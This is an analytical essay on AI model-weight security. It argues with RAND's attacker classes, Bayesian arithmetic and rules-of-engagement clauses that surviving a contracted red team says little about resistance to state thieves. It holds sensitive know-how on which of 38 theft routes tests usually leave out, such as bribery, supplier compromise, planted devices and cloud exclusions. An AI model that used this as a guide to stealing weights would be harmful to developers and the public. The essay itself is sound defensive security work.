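# Why surviving simulated attackers does not prove security against real states

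## What a security red team does and what a state attacker can do

In computer security, a red team is a group that an organisation authorises to attack it. The team imitates an adversary with a particular goal, such as copying a secret file or taking over a payment system, and most of the defenders usually do not know that a test is under way. Banks, government agencies and technology companies commission these attacks. The organisation learns where it is weak when the red team gets through. Some organisations go much further when the red team fails, and conclude that they are secure even against a foreign intelligence service.

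That conclusion matters a great deal to the companies that build the most capable AI systems, because they hold a file that a state might badly want.

### What a thief gets

A modern AI model consists mostly of billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of an industry group on AI security, described weights as massive matrices that mostly sit in specialised data centres, though some developers still kept copies on researchers' laptops.

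*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American nonprofit research organisation RAND, is the standard work on protecting weights from theft. Its economic argument is that stealing a model costs far less than training one. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words at 2024 prices. A thief who copies the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into), some chips and a few competent engineers, but these are cheap compared with training.

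The developer's safeguards stop working once the model is stolen. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, discussed them in an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The developer monitors what customers ask and can cut them off, but a thief avoids this by running the model on other computers. The developer also trains the model to behave in certain ways, such as refusing to help with weapons, but a thief can remove these behaviors with a little more training.

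A developer cannot recall a copied model the way it can change a stolen password. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. The developer therefore has to stop every attempt to steal the weights for as long as the model remains dangerous or valuable.

### Penetration tests, red teams and bug bounties

People use these terms loosely, and the differences affect what a result can mean.

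A penetration test is an authorised search for exploitable weaknesses in named systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines penetration testing in its glossary as a test in which assessors try to defeat a system's security features while "typically working under specific constraints". It usually produces a list of flaws to fix.

A red team pursues a goal and uses flaws only as a means to reach it. NIST defines a *red team* as a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack". Its purpose is to improve security by demonstrating what successful attacks would do and what works for the defenders, not to certify that an organisation is safe. In control *CA-8 Penetration Testing* of its security controls catalogue, NIST adds that penetration testing may happen largely in a laboratory, whereas red-team exercises give a more comprehensive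 assessment under real-world conditions.

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find and report flaws. The outsiders choose where to look and for how long, so if no reports come in, the software may be sound, or they may have been working on something else.

Of the three, the red team comes closest to a real attack, which is why its failures make such tempting evidence.

### One engagement, from contract to report

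European banking has the most formal version of the process. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a rulebook for red-team tests on live systems, divides a test into preparation, threat intelligence, red-team testing and closure. EU law requires large banks to undergo a test of this general kind at least every three years, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's note *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025).

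During preparation, the client and the testers agree on the scope (what the testers may touch) and the rules of engagement (what they may do to it, and when they must stop). A small control team inside the organisation knows about the test and manages it. Threat intelligence specialists then work out who might plausibly attack the organisation and how, and the testers turn that into a plan. The ECB (2025) asks in its guidance for the plan to include the flags (the things whose capture counts as success), the expected path to each, a schedule, and any "leg-ups" (help that the control team may give). The ECB (2025) requires active testing to last at least twelve weeks. The testers then write their report and review the events with the defenders.

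*Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, published in November 2024, shows how messy a real engagement can be. It describes a test that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran on an American infrastructure operator. The operator asked for the test and agreed on the outline with CISA, and the work took about three months. The testers started with no inside knowledge of the operator's technology. They researched its staff and sent deceptive emails to 13 people. One recipient ran the malicious programs, but a security control that the testers had not known about blocked them. The testers then searched the operator's internet-facing machines and found a web server that already had a back door, apparently left over from earlier security testing by an outsider.

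The CISA team used that way in and immediately reported it to the trusted agents, the few insiders who knew of the test, whereas a spy would have kept it secret. The team reported it because a real criminal could have used it too. The warning led the defenders to search for intruders, and over several weeks they cut the testers' access to four machines. Eventually the testers and the trusted agents agreed that the defenders should stop evicting the team and just watch it.

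The trusted agents also supplied the list of primary targets. The testers took control of the operator's Windows network and reached several sensitive business systems. CISA reported that they never found a path to the network that housed the operator's industrial equipment. The test did not establish whether a path existed, only that one team did not find one in three months.

Reporting the back door made the testers' job harder than a spy's, but calling off the defenders made it easier.

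Some tests deliberately imitate states. CISA (2024) described its 2023 test of a federal agency as starting with a "no-notice, long-term simulation" of nation-state activity. The agency failed to notice for five months, according to ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program*. A good team can copy a state's patience and habits, but matching its payroll is harder, and RAND gives some numbers on this.

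### RAND's five classes of attacker

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), part of RAND's later work on protecting research secrets, reprints the definitions. Each definition describes an operation at the upper end of its class, which includes comparable and somewhat weaker operations.

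| Class | People | Time | Budget for this operation | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access; or an insider with fewer resources but significant access |
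| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | One year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access from decades of work |

The CISA engagement's duration puts it in the OC3 row. OC5 has a hundred times as many people as OC3 and a thousand times as much money.

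The thousand people in an OC5 operation include hackers as well as specialists in human intelligence (recruiting and running sources) and physical operations. Their expertise is years ahead of anything published, so defenders may face methods they have never heard of. They have legal cover from their own government for acts that would put a private tester in prison. In addition to the billion dollars, they can use the state's interception of communications infrastructure and the tools and footholds left from earlier operations. RAND pointed out that this reuse makes cost a poor guide to what a state can do, because a state that has already paid to develop a capability can use it again for much less.

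OC4 and OC5 also describe operations rather than countries. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year and that they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of top priorities. Whether an AI company could withstand a given state therefore depends partly on how much that state wants its model weights.

These figures are informed judgements, given in round numbers. The experts largely agreed about what the lower three classes could do but differed much more over OC4 and OC5. Many of the national security specialists said that the vast majority of the top-level attacks they knew of had never become public, so an outsider cannot check the upper rows against a record of cases. Still, the figures would have to be wrong by a very large factor before an OC5 operation were comparable in scale to a three-month contract.

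### The five security levels

RAND paired the attackers with five levels of protection, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the class with the same number. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, an SL2 system most professional opportunists, an SL3 system crime syndicates and insiders, and an SL4 system most standard operations by leading institutions. RAND uses weaker wording for an SL5 system, which "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

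SL3 calls for two independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. SL4 calls for four layers and SL5 for eight. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. Designs have followed, including RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, which proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities with very limited outside connections.

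SL2 on this scale requires an outside penetration test. SL3 requires an elite, well-funded external team that gets the system's design, its code and employee credentials. At SL4, the testers need a record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services. These tests are part of a long list of requirements that also includes guards, limits on who may use the weights, and hardware that restricts how fast data can leave, so an organisation does not reach a level just by passing its test.

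### The disputed inference

The argument at issue runs: "a skilled team failed to take the weights, so a state would fail too."

Surviving a red team does not prove that a company is secure against states, although the testers may have been excellent and the defences they faced were real. The company could still be secure if it is well defended, since a few of RAND's own experts thought that the SL3 measures would be enough against every class of attacker, and they may be right.

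RAND's classes nest, which means that each one includes all the capacities of those below it. If ten contractors can steal the weights, a thousand state operatives with the same opening can steal them as well, and a red team's success therefore carries upward. A red team's failure does not. To carry it from ten people to a thousand, the argument needs four further assumptions, which the sections below test in turn:

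- Same routes. The state would try only the ways in that the testers tried. RAND listed 38 ways to get at weights, bribery and compromised suppliers among them, and a contract can put any of these off limits.
- Same effort. The state would give up about when the testers did. In a 2022 test that CISA (2023) described, the team had a viable plan for reaching a second sensitive system and could not complete it before the assessment period ended.
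- Same abilities. The state would have no tools, secret software flaws or sources inside the company that the testers lacked.
- Same target. Whatever the testers failed to reach was the thing the state would go after, behind the same defences. If they were chasing a dummy file on one server, the result also has to hold for the real weights, and for every other copy of them.

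## How much a failed attack should change an assessment

Few contracts, if any, satisfy all four of those assumptions, but a test that partly satisfies them still provides some information. Probability theory can be used to calculate how much. With plausible numbers the amount is small, and repeating the same test cannot raise it past a fixed limit.

### When finding nothing is evidence

Failing to find something can be strong evidence that it is absent, so the popular saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is wrong as a general rule. The strength of the evidence depends on how hard the thing would have been to miss. Someone who looks into a garage and sees no elephant has excellent evidence that there isn't one, but someone who glances in and sees no spider has learned almost nothing about whether there are spiders.

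The philosopher Elliott Sober made this precise with the law of likelihood. An observation favours one hypothesis over another if it was more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. In Sober's fossil example, finding a fossil midway between two living species supports the idea that they share an ancestor. Failing to find one counts against that idea, but only weakly if such animals rarely fossilise, because the search would probably have failed even if the two species did share an ancestor.

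A red team's failure to get in is strong evidence that there is no way in if the team would probably have found one, and weak evidence if it would probably have missed it. If the contract ruled out the route a state would use, the failure is no evidence about that route, because the team never tested it.

Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects to this account because geologists who study the distant past rely on missing evidence even where they had no strong expectation of finding any. Brewer argues instead that a missing find is useful because it gives researchers a framework for investigating the other assumptions around their hypothesis. The objection works against the view that absence counts only when a find was highly expected. It is weaker against the law of likelihood, which gives a weak search a small weight instead of none. Brewer's suggestion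 is still a good one for security, since a company can learn a lot by asking whether its testers failed because of a control or a deadline.

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1969) made a stronger version of this point about software, arguing that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. His example was a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. There are 2^54 possible pairs, and trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years, even though each multiplication took only tens of microseconds. Testers could therefore check only a negligible fraction of the pairs and might miss whole classes of critical cases.

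Testing can occasionally prove that a flaw is absent. As the newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, a tester can prove a function correct by trying every input if the inputs are few enough. A company can settle some narrow security questions this way, such as whether any of its 200 servers still accepts the factory password. But it cannot list everything a spy might try.

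Deliberate sabotage makes the search even harder. Cynthia Irvine, a computer scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School, imagined a saboteur who hides a secret eight-character name and eight-character password in a system's code. Testers who can only type at the login screen would face about 10^38 combinations, which Irvine calculated would take a billion fast machines about 10^14 years to try.

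Dijkstra's remedy was to use knowledge of how the circuit is built instead of treating it as a sealed box. A company can do the same. If no cable connects two networks, an engineer can rule out a whole family of attacks that a tester could only sample. This evidence adds to the test result and may well be stronger.

### What one clean result is worth

In this section, a company is *resistant* if a given state attacker, making a serious attempt in a given period, would fail to get the model weights, and *vulnerable* if the attacker would succeed. How much a red team's failed attack should change an assessment depends on how probable that failure was if the company is resistant and how probable it was if the company is vulnerable.

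We can reasonably assume that a resistant company was certain to pass the test, since a company that can hold off a thousand state operatives can hold off ten contractors. This assumption gives passing as much weight as possible, because any chance of a resistant company failing would make passing weaker evidence of resistance.

If the company is vulnerable, some route would work for the state. That route is within the scope of the test with probability c. If it is in scope, the testers find it and follow it to the end with probability d. They therefore expose the weakness with probability cd, and a vulnerable company gets a clean result with probability 1 − cd.

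The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second:

likelihood ratio = 1 / (1 − cd)

We then apply Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability, by multiplying the odds that the company is resistant by this ratio. Each of the four assumptions from the disputed inference affects c or d. Different routes and a different target lower c, while less effort and weaker abilities lower d.

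The numbers in this example are made up. Before the test, a board member thinks there is a 10% chance that the company could resist a particular state. The contract covers 40% of the ways the state might succeed (c = 0.4), and the testers have an even chance of finding an in-scope route (d = 0.5). So cd is 0.2, and the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.8, or 1.25. The prior odds are 1 to 9, or about 0.111. Multiplying by 1.25 gives odds of about 0.139, which is a probability of 12.2%.

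So the board member's estimate should rise from 10% to 12.2%, a small change for months of skilled work. The test is like a cancer screen that never flags a healthy patient but catches only one in five people who have cancer. A negative result from that screen would not reassure a patient much.

Although the board member was 90% sure that the company was vulnerable, they should still have expected it to pass the test. A resistant company always passes and a vulnerable one passes 80% of the time, so the chance of a clean result was 10% + (90% × 0.8), or 82%.

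Suppose the company's security chief argues that the test was much better than this, with c and d both at 0.9. The ratio would rise to about 5.3 and the board member's 10% would become 37%, so the company would still be more likely vulnerable than resistant. To bring the board member to 50%, cd would have to be about 0.89, which means the testers would have to catch about eight out of nine vulnerable companies.

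A defender of the test might fairly object that vulnerable companies rarely have exactly one route in, and the formula can account for this. If there are several routes, c becomes the chance that at least one is in scope, and d the chance that the testers find at least one of those. If five routes are in scope and the testers have an independent 50% chance of finding each, they will find at least one about 97% of the time. A clean result is therefore fairly good evidence against general sloppiness. The vulnerable companies that still pass will mostly be those with only one or two obscure routes, or with routes outside the test's scope, and a state has the patience to look for these.

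A broader form of the objection is that a company that defends its network well probably screens its staff and guards its buildings well too. The estimate of c should account for this. If companies with a hole somewhere tend to have one inside the scope as well, c is higher than a count of forbidden methods would suggest. But anyone who makes this argument should give some reason to think that good network security goes together with good staff screening and building security, since different departments often run them.

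Nobody can measure c exactly, because it depends partly on routes that no one has thought of. The contract helps with an estimate by listing what the testers could not do. In *Penetration Testing: A Duet* (2002), Geer and Harthorne argued that the list of possible insecurities is unknowable, so a tester can no more prove security than a doctor can prove that a patient has no hidden disease. They are right about proof, but doctors still make good use of negative results when they know roughly how often a test misses the disease. A rough range for cd would put a board in a similar position.

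People often treat a failed simulated attack as proof of security. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, described the same habit in the red-teaming of AI models, where testers try to coax a model into producing harmful output. The results indicate how the model might fail, but people often treat them as a guarantee that it will not.

### Why more of the same test stops helping

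A company that gets a small benefit from one clean test might order ten more. If each new team has a fresh chance d of finding an in-scope route, the chance that all of n teams miss it is (1 − d)^n, which soon becomes tiny. But if the state's route is out of scope, every team misses it every time. The chance that a vulnerable company passes all n tests is therefore

(1 − c) + c(1 − d)^n

This never falls below 1 − c, however large n becomes, so the likelihood ratio can never exceed 1 / (1 − c), about 1.67 in the example. The board member's 10% rises to 12.2% after one clean test, 13.7% after two and 14.6% after three, but never exceeds 15.6%.

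The limit also holds for people who start out more optimistic. The table uses the same illustrative values, c = 0.4 and d = 0.5.

| Chance of being resistant, before testing | After one clean test | Limit after endless clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.2% | 15.6% |
| 50% | 55.6% | 62.5% |
| 90% | 91.8% | 93.8% |

In every row, the person's final opinion depends mostly on their initial one. Someone who says "we are 94% sure, and we have been tested many times" may have been 90% sure before any testing.

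Widening the scope works much better. Suppose the company hires one team of the same quality but doubles the scope of the test, so that c is 0.8 and d is still 0.5. The likelihood ratio is again 1.67, so one clean result from the wider test is as strong evidence as an endless series of clean results from the narrow one.

Repeat tests do worse than the formula suggests because the teams' chances are not independent. Testers learn from the same courses and use many of the same tools, so the second team tends to miss what the first team missed. Some weaknesses are also nearly impossible to find, so d stays close to zero however many teams look. Schell (1979), in *Computer Security*, described a US Air Force "tiger team", an early kind of red team, that planted a trap door in the master copy of an operating system called Multics, using fewer than 10 instructions out of 100,000. The manufacturer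 could not find it, even knowing that it existed and how it worked.

### What one successful attack is worth

If the red team succeeds, however, the chance that the company is resistant falls to zero, because in the simple model a resistant company never fails the test.

In a real test, a successful attack does not quite prove that the company is vulnerable. The testers may have had help that no real attacker would get, or may have reached a dummy file that was easier to reach than the real weights. But they can document their route, so a reader can check for these problems. If, after that check, there is still one chance in a thousand that testers would succeed against a resistant company, then with c and d as before, they would succeed against a vulnerable one 200 times in a thousand. Someone who was 90% confident that the company was resistant should drop to about 4%. If the testers had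 failed, that person's confidence would have risen to about 92%.

A successful attack should change an assessment much more than a failed one. Testers need only one working route to show that a company is vulnerable, but to show that it is resistant they would have to rule out every route, including the ones they never tried.

Schell's experience shows how informative a successful attack can be. The tiger teams worked as ordinary users with limited access, and in every evaluation Schell joined, they found serious weaknesses within hours or days. On one IBM machine that held sensitive procurement data, they only had to ask for the password file by name. These results disproved a series of confident claims by manufacturers and Air Force officials, and the claims could not have been defended by arguing about scope.

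A successful attack proves only that the system was vulnerable at the time, and the company will presumably fix the hole. The fix is not strong evidence that the system is now resistant. Honeywell, the maker of Multics, produced a new version that corrected all the flaws in the tiger team's report. The team broke into that version too, through a flaw that the corrections had introduced.

### Ten clean tests in a row

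Statisticians have another method for interpreting a run of tests without a failure, and it doesn't require estimates of c, d or the prior. It is used in medicine, for example when a surgeon has done an operation many times without a disaster and wants to know how safe it is.

Suppose that each test has the same unknown chance p of ending in a successful intrusion and that the tests are independent. The chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)^n. To get an upper limit at 95% confidence, find the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

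(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

At the usual 95% confidence level, a company that has survived ten out of ten simulated attacks can rule out only that attacks of this kind succeed more than 25.9% of the time. After a single test, it can rule out only a success rate above 95%.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the statistician Hanley's shortcut: if an event has not occurred in n trials, the upper limit on its probability is about 3/n. They gave this shortcut for n above 30. At n = 10 it would give 30%, but the exact formula is better for security tests because n is nearly always small.

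Lowering the limit to 1% would take 299 clean tests. Run one after another, with the European Central Bank's minimum of twelve weeks of active testing for each, they would take almost 69 years. A limit that sounds tolerable for one attack may not be tolerable for several. If each attempt really had a 26% chance of success, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed 59% of the time, and a developer cannot get stolen weights back.

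The 26% limit is also a worst case, and using it as the best estimate would be a mistake. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* criticizes the whole approach of quoting upper limits to be conservative, because it can lead to bad decisions. The paper recommends being "candid" instead, by putting everything known into the prior and then using the full range of the result. Analysts who want a supposedly neutral prior still have to choose one, and the choice affects the estimate. After ten clean tests, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 8.3% under one common neutral prior, which treats every value of p as equally likely, and 4.5% under another, the Jeffreys prior.

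These figures all describe p, the chance that one more attack like the ten contract tests would succeed, with similar people, tools and rules. They don't apply to an attack by a state, just as a surgeon who has operated on ten healthy young patients without a death has learned very little about the risk to frail old ones.

### A record with no known thefts

Some companies cite their history instead of their tests. They say real attackers have been trying for years and nobody has taken the weights. Unlike simulated attackers, real ones aren't bound by rules of engagement, but this record has two other weaknesses.

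Nobody knows how many serious attacks a real system has faced. Geer (2015) argued that the things that could go wrong in computer networks are too many to count, so analysts cannot work out a reliable failure rate. A company that has had five quiet years may have beaten off twenty serious state operations, or no state may have tried yet. Geer also argued that each day without a major attack does not make one less likely, only more surprising when it comes. Taken literally, this is too strong, since a quiet period is at least slightly more probable if the defences are good. But the difference is tiny if few serious attackers have tried.

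The other weakness is that a theft of data can go unnoticed, because the owner still has the original. If the company would probably have missed a theft, "no known theft" was nearly as probable with a theft as without one, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Schell's example was Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. The British were reading its messages from early in the war, and the Germans went on trusting it even though they were puzzled by how much the Allies knew about their submarines' positions. Schell wrote that "the absence of demonstrated compromise is absolutely not a demonstration of security," and complained that some people were already using the lack of hard intelligence about break-ins as evidence that Air Force computers were secure.

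### What the sceptic owes

This reasoning may seem to favour the sceptic too much. Whatever test a company passes, someone can reply that a state would have tried something else, even if the company has spent a fortune on wider and longer tests.

Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that a break-in shows a system is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure, because a break-in might not have happened yet. Nothing could therefore refute the claim that a system is insecure. Nor could anything refute the claim that a particular measure is necessary for security, because that would require showing that a system without the measure is secure.

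Herley worried that the list of recommended defences can only grow, because new attacks, real or imagined, can always justify adding a defence and no evidence can ever justify dropping one. Some of the advice becomes absurd. Herley cited a calculation that a user with a separate strong password for each of 100 accounts would have to memorise as much random information as the first 1,362 digits of pi. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble.

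Herley's argument does not justify inferring security against states from a clean test, because it starts from the premise that no observation can establish security. The company's claim to be secure is refutable, since a single detected theft would disprove it, but it could still have little evidence behind it.

Sceptics who make this argument do have to name routes that a state could take. Herley gives "a sufficiently motivated attacker would get in" as an example of a phrase so elastic that nobody can ever show that its conditions were met, and "a state could still do it" has the same problem. A sceptic who refuses to name any routes can set c in the formula as close to zero as they like, and so dismiss every test as worthless without evidence.

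Herley recommends stating the conditions under which the claim would turn out false, and assuming attackers with realistic limits on their knowledge and budgets. A sceptic about a particular company would therefore name the routes an attacker could take and give each a probability. If c is 0.4, the sceptic should account for the other 0.6, perhaps by assigning half of it to bribed or coerced employees and much of the rest to tampered equipment. The company can dispute those figures or pay for a test that covers one of the routes. The sceptic can also predict, for example, that a team of ten with an ordinary employee's login and permission to approach staff will reach the weights within six months. If that team fails, the sceptic has to raise the estimate of the company's resistance by whatever amount the stated c and d require.

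## Rules of engagement and what contracts leave out

The rules of engagement, the document that sets the test's limits, are a starting point for estimating c, the chance that a state's route lies within the test's scope. Most of those limits exist for good reasons, but a foreign intelligence service would not have to respect any of them.

### The document, clause by clause

NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, SP 800-115 (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), includes a template for rules of engagement. GitLab's *Red Team Rules of Engagement*, which the software company wrote for its in-house team, is a working example. Its February 2025 version covers much of the same ground as the template. Moberly (2025) updated that version in October, in *Refresh Red Team rules of engagement*.

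Authorisation matters most, although the template leaves the signatures to the last page. Breaking into computers is normally a crime, and signed permission makes it legitimate work. The training company SANS offers a worksheet for writing the rules, whose stated goal is to keep testers "out of orange jump suits at the state penitentiary". Scarfone and colleagues want signatures from at least the leader of the test team and the client's senior management. At GitLab, a covert operation also needs approval from everyone who will know about it. Each additional person who signs learns that a test is coming, and administrators sometimes tighten their settings for a test and loosen them again afterwards.

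The rules then identify the targets, usually by network address, along with an "exclude list" of systems that the testers must leave alone. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of a payroll database that a company considers too important to risk. GitLab instead puts every system it manages in scope, but any employee can ask the team to exclude one.

The section on methods has to name forbidden methods in a way that "leaves no room for interpretation", as Scarfone and colleagues put it. Some limits slow a method down without banning it. Praetorian's *Rules of Engagement (RoE) for Continuous Internal Security Testing* limits the testing firm to one guess per account per hour when it tries common passwords across many accounts, because the client's safety and stability come first.

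The permitted hours also protect the client. The template suggests testing a working site in the evening, when an accident would disturb fewer people. GitLab's team tries not to set off alarms at weekends or on holidays, because that would call colleagues back to work, whereas a spy might choose a holiday because those colleagues are away.

The testers also give the client a list of people to call and the network addresses of their own machines, so that administrators can tell the test from a real attack. Scarfone and colleagues note that administrators can set their monitoring to ignore those addresses, which makes the testers' job easier than a spy's. At GitLab, security directors can ask in a private chat channel whether suspicious activity is a test, and the testing team pauses until the directors have an answer.

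Stop conditions cover accidents and real intruders. Scarfone and colleagues recommend that testers who find signs of a real attacker stop work on the affected systems while the client responds. Under GitLab's *How the Red Team Operates*, an operation also ends when the defenders detect it or the team reveals it. A state, by contrast, can lose one foothold and come back through another.

Testers must also follow rules for storing, sending and destroying what they collect. Scarfone and colleagues treat this material as dangerous in itself, since network plans and lists of weaknesses would show an attacker where to strike. Some clients don't let outside testers see any of it after the final report is in. An intelligence service would keep the material and use it for its next operation.

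### The usual exclusions

A test could crash a client's production systems, the live machines that customers depend on, so clients often have testers attack a duplicate instead. But the duplicate may lack a forgotten account or a hurried change that would let a spy into the original. This gap is serious for an AI developer because the servers that answer customers' questions must hold a copy of the model's weights.

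Cloud providers, which rent out computers and storage, are harder to include in a test because the client doesn't own their systems. Scarfone and colleagues say that when part of a network belongs to someone else, the owner must usually consent in writing. The big providers have replaced individual consent with published rules. Under the rules current in mid-2026, Microsoft lets customers test what they run on its cloud, Azure, and encourages them to try to break out of some of the shared compartments that keep customers apart. But they have to stop as soon as they succeed, because going "beyond initial proof of concept" is "strictly prohibited". The company also bans deceptive emails to its staff and the use of anyone else's passwords, including leaked ones. Without permission, testers may not take data such as "model architectures, model weights, training code". Microsoft may interrupt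 an attack even if it is part of a valid test.

A developer that keeps its weights on Azure can therefore hire people to steal them from its own account, but not through Microsoft. Microsoft's guidance for customers lists these acts as forbidden "regardless of authorization", so a contract cannot permit them.

Other providers set similar limits. Google's *Cloud Security FAQ* tells customers they needn't give notice but must make sure their tests affect only their own projects. AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting* lets customers test their own systems on a list of Amazon's cloud services without prior approval. A rule quoted on the company's help forum, AWS re:Post, bars them from testing the AWS services themselves. AWS bans all customer penetration tests of one product, Connect Customer, because of the "inherent risk of damage". The Chinese version of Azure requires approval and seven days' notice,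 on the grounds that a test can look exactly like a real attack.

The providers have a strong case for restricting tests, because thousands of other customers share their machines and never agreed to be part of one. The providers also test themselves, and their defences may well be better than the developer's. But a state can attack a provider directly, and RAND lists both Google and Microsoft among organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches.

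Testers also need consent to attack a client's suppliers, which usually have no published policy on such tests. A firm that makes software for hundreds of clients has little reason to let one of them attack it, so testers leave it out. A state can break into the supplier anyway and hide malicious code in the next update that the client installs.

Employees' homes and personal devices are off limits to protect privacy, and because an employer can't give permission on behalf of an employee's family. GitLab's team will not touch home networks, approach staff through personal email or social networks, or call an employee's personal phone unless the employee has volunteered the number. A state, however, can start with an engineer's home router or private email account, where the company's security staff can't see the attack.

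Exclusions can stay in the rules after the reason for them has gone. In *Draft*, a proposal to widen GitLab's rules, Moberly explained that the company had put its laptops out of bounds when they had no central management or specialised monitoring software, so there was little point in testing whether anyone would notice an attack. That reason no longer applied once the company had the software. The later rules let the team attack a laptop if its user has opted in, but the people who volunteer may well be more careful than those who don't.

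The case for a ban is clearest for tactics that put pressure on individuals. No client can authorise blackmail, and a fake bribe could wreck a career or a friendship even if everyone learned the truth the next day. Testers therefore mostly stick to deception, such as a false email from the IT department. Intelligence services, by contrast, recruit and threaten people as part of their ordinary work.

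Rules of engagement also exclude deliberate disruption. Microsoft forbids attempts to overwhelm its services with traffic "under all circumstances". This exclusion probably matters least for the theft of weights, since a thief who wants to stay hidden has little use for an outage. A state could still cause an outage to distract the defenders, whereas GitLab's team promises not to mislead its security colleagues through official channels.

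### From contract to coverage table

A client can put all this in a table that lists attack methods and marks which ones the contract allowed. GitLab already does something similar. After each operation, its team maps what it did onto MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of cyber attack techniques, and produces two heatmaps of the techniques covered, one for that operation and one for all past operations combined.

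RAND's list of 38 attack vectors is better suited to a developer worried about its model weights, because it includes burglary and bribery as well as hacking. RAND included a method if it found evidence that attackers had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought the method was likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public.

Suppose that an AI developer hires ten testers for twelve weeks to copy a dummy file stored with the weights. They may attack the company's own network and cloud accounts, send deceptive emails to work addresses, and try once to talk their way into the head office. The company will also hand them four things that they may not get for themselves:

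- a foothold on one server, as if they had found a zero-day (a software flaw unknown to anyone who could fix it)
- a harmless package inside the company's code, as if they had tampered with an outside library
- a login that the company had issued to a supplier
- the login of an employee who has agreed to play the part of a bribed colleague.

Everything else is out of scope. In the table, "exercised" means the testers could try the method, and "simulated" means the company gave them the method's result.

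| RAND's category | Exercised | Simulated | Untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Flaws that have a fix; reported flaws without a full fix | A single zero-day | A large supply of zero-days |
| Compromising credentials (4) | Social engineering; password cracking; exposed credentials; widening access already gained | None | None |
| Undermining access control (4) | Flaws in its code; flaws in its encryption or authentication | None | Deliberate back doors; secret material that undermines a protocol |
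| Bypassing the main security system (3) | Configuration mistakes; less secure copies of the data; less secure ways to log in | None | None |
| AI-specific attacks (5) | Existing flaws in machine-learning software; prompts that make a system run code | None | Sabotaged machine-learning components; model extraction; model distillation |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks (3) | None | None | Networks cut off from the internet; leaked signals; wiretaps |
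| Physical access (7) | Getting past entry controls | None | Direct access to sensitive systems; planted portable devices; devices kept elsewhere; defeating hardware protection; armed break-in; military takeover |
| Supply chain (3) | None | Code built into the company's own; vendors with access to information | Services and equipment the company uses |
| Human intelligence (5) | None | Bribes and cooperation | Extortion; planted job candidates; leverage over the organisation; access that the organisation approved |
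| Total (38) | 14 | 4 | 20 |

Extraction and distillation are ways of imitating a model by studying its answers, so a contract about a stolen file easily misses them.

The untouched column includes cheap methods as well as exotic ones. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device, so an amateur could afford one kind of planted device. RAND judged eight of the 38 methods likely to be feasible only for the two strongest classes of attacker. A test designed around criminals could reasonably omit those eight, but a test used to support a claim about security against states would have to include them.

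The table can overstate how much was tested, because it lists methods but not the machines they were used on. If the contract kept the testers away from the production servers, they tried password cracking only on the other systems. A careful client would mark each method separately for each important group of systems.

### Reading c from the table

The simplest estimate counts each exercised method as one and each simulated method as half, because a simulation tests the defences behind the first step but not the step itself. The total is 16 out of 38, so c is 0.42, close to the 0.4 in the board member's example.

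But a plain count treats a military takeover as if it were as likely as a deceptive email. Each method should instead count in proportion to the chance that the state's successful route would depend on it. In this contract the split that matters most is between the first four categories, which are ordinary digital attacks, and the other five. The test earns 11.5 points out of 15 for the digital methods, or 0.767, and 4.5 out of 23 for the rest, or 0.196. If w is the probability that the state's route is digital, then

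c = 0.767w + 0.196(1 − w)

The next table shows how this affects the estimate of the board member who initially gave the company a 10% chance of resisting the state. As before, the testers have an even chance of finding an in-scope route (d = 0.5).

| Chance that the state's route is digital (w) | c | After one clean test | Limit after endless clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.31 | 11.6% | 13.9% |
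| 39% (the plain count) | 0.42 | 12.3% | 16.1% |
| 50% | 0.48 | 12.8% | 17.6% |
| 80% | 0.65 | 14.1% | 24.1% |

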